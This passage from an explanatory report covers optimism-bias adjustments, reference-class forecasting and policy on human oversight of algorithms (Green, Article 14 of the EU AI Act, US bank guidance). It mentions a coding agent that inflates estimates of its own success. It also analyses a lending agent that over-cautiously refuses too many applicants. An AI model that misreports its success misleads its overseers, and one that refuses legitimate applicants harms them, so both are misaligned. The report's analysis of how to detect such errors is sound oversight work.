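Departments without records of their own can use generic percentages from HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*. The consultancy Mott MacDonald produced these figures in 2002, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) still appears to be the latest edition.

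The Treasury illustrates the method with a specialist hospital that planners expect to cost £100 million. The starting adjustment for an unusual building is 51%, which raises the estimate to £151 million. The planners then reduce the adjustment to reflect the causes of past overruns that they have dealt with. They have dealt fully with four causes, including weak contractors and complex design, which together account for 15% of the adjustment. They have also dealt with 40% of the problems caused by inadequate business cases, which account for another 23%. This removes about 24% of the adjustment (15 + 0.4 × 23), lowering it from 51% to 39% and the estimate to £139 million. The precautions cost another £0.9 million.

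The planners have an incentive to overstate how many of the causes they have dealt with, so the Treasury wants someone independent to verify each reduction.

An adjustment can also overshoot if planners have already added a reserve for unexpected costs. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* explains that its percentages compare final costs with estimates that exclude such reserves. Suppose a project has an estimate of 100, a reserve of 10 and a final cost of 120. The final cost is 20% above the estimate but only about 9% above the full budget of 110. Adding 20% to that budget would give 132, which is 12 too high.

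The evidence for reference-class forecasting is encouraging but limited. The UK government's transport report cites a study of 420 building projects in Turkey, where the method forecast costs more accurately than conventional methods and did best in the early stages. The report also cites studies of nine and ten British offshore wind farms, which found that the method made projects more likely to finish on time and on budget. But a bigger budget is easier to meet even if the forecast behind it is inaccurate.

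Oxford Global Projects also has an interest in the method's success, and outsiders can't easily check its figures. The UK government's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* says its reviewers could not repeat the analysis because the data were confidential. The data also include only completed projects, so survivorship bias may hide some of the worst failures.

The consultancy itself says the method beats others only if the past projects are similar to the new one, large enough and numerous enough. It considers 20 to 30 projects enough, and expects the best results from combining their record with a detailed estimate of the new project. Homes England, the government's housing agency, allows reference-class forecasts to replace the generic percentages where staff can show that the forecasts are accurate.

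The same approach can correct a coding agent's inflated estimates of its own success. A manager should start from the share of similar tasks the agent has completed correctly.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many governments allow algorithms to influence important decisions as long as a person oversees them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and other official documents on this oversight. He argues that these rules can do harm.

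1. The rules treat an algorithm as acceptable if a person can check or overrule its decisions.
2. This protects the public only if people can catch the algorithm's errors.
3. Most research suggests that people can't do so reliably.
4. The rules therefore give agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms, and let them blame the employee who approved a decision when it turns out badly.

The override studies support premise 3 for most reviewers but not all, since the spare-parts merchants and a tenth of the judges improved on the algorithm. The premise is stronger for small directional biases than Green's evidence suggests, because even a careful reviewer can't see a 3-point error in a single case.

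The conclusion also depends on what agencies would do without such rules. Some might give up a faulty algorithm, but others might use it with no human check. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, fits Green's account. According to the EDPS, employees were responsible for reviewing automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits, but managers set targets for the number of notices issued, and many employees processed the notices without a proper review.

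Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, and provide evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could start using the algorithm.

This would put the burden of proof on the agency, and a public review could expose an existing bias. It would not catch a bias that appears later, for example when default rates change, unless approval depended on continuing audits. Requiring approval could also be over-cautious. In the bail study, the algorithm did considerably better than the judges, so a long delay would also harm people.

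According to Faas and colleagues, Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective human oversight. Overseers must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own actions (not exhausted, for instance) and be motivated to do the job properly.

Good motives may be the hardest of these to ensure. The EDPS describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied hiring and lending decisions by 1,400 professionals. The professionals were no more inclined to follow an AI's recommendations when it was designed to be fair, and they tended to put the company's interests first.

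Johann Laux instead assumes that overseers will sometimes fail. His proposals, which the EDPS summarises, include rotating overseers, having several people decide together, a right to challenge decisions in court, and publishing tests of how well the oversight works. He would also require organisations to justify their use of an algorithm. He and Green both see a need for evidence, but Green would make public approval a condition of using the algorithm.

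### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers have delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date in this amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, applies to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products.

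Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not require anyone to measure whether errors lean in one direction. An over-cautious lending agent might threaten those rights if it mainly refused members of a protected group, but perhaps not if it refused too many people from all groups. The article also covers relying too much on a system, but not rejecting good advice.

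Other articles of the Act require accuracy and monitoring after launch, which could reveal a directional bias. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's performance measures are poorly suited to AI agents, and point out that many agents won't count as high-risk. For example, an agent that orders stock for a shop is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The EDPS guidance creates no duties, since it expressly offers no legal interpretation. It recommends regular external audits of how far staff depend on the system, how well its displays work, and whether training and workplace culture encourage staff to challenge it, but it doesn't list the direction of the system's errors among the things to audit. Its advice on training suggests that organisations might tell overseers to watch especially for false alarms or for misses, depending on which does more harm. That is sensible when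 one does more harm than the other, but an organisation that looks for only one kind of error won't notice if it has overcorrected.

American bank regulators come closest to asking banks to check for directional bias. On 17 April 2026, they replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The new version describes comparing a model's output with real outcomes, and says that a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model if there are "persistent deviations" (which could be in either direction) beyond the bank's own limits.

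However, the guidance is not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdraws the 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. It says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

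Each bank sets its own limits, so it could investigate only when defaults are higher than predicted. With the 784 loans described earlier, it would act on 95 defaults but ignore 61. A bank that wants to catch over-caution has to set a lower limit on defaults as well as an upper one. It also has to lend to some of the people its agent would refuse, which neither the American guidance nor the AI Act requires.
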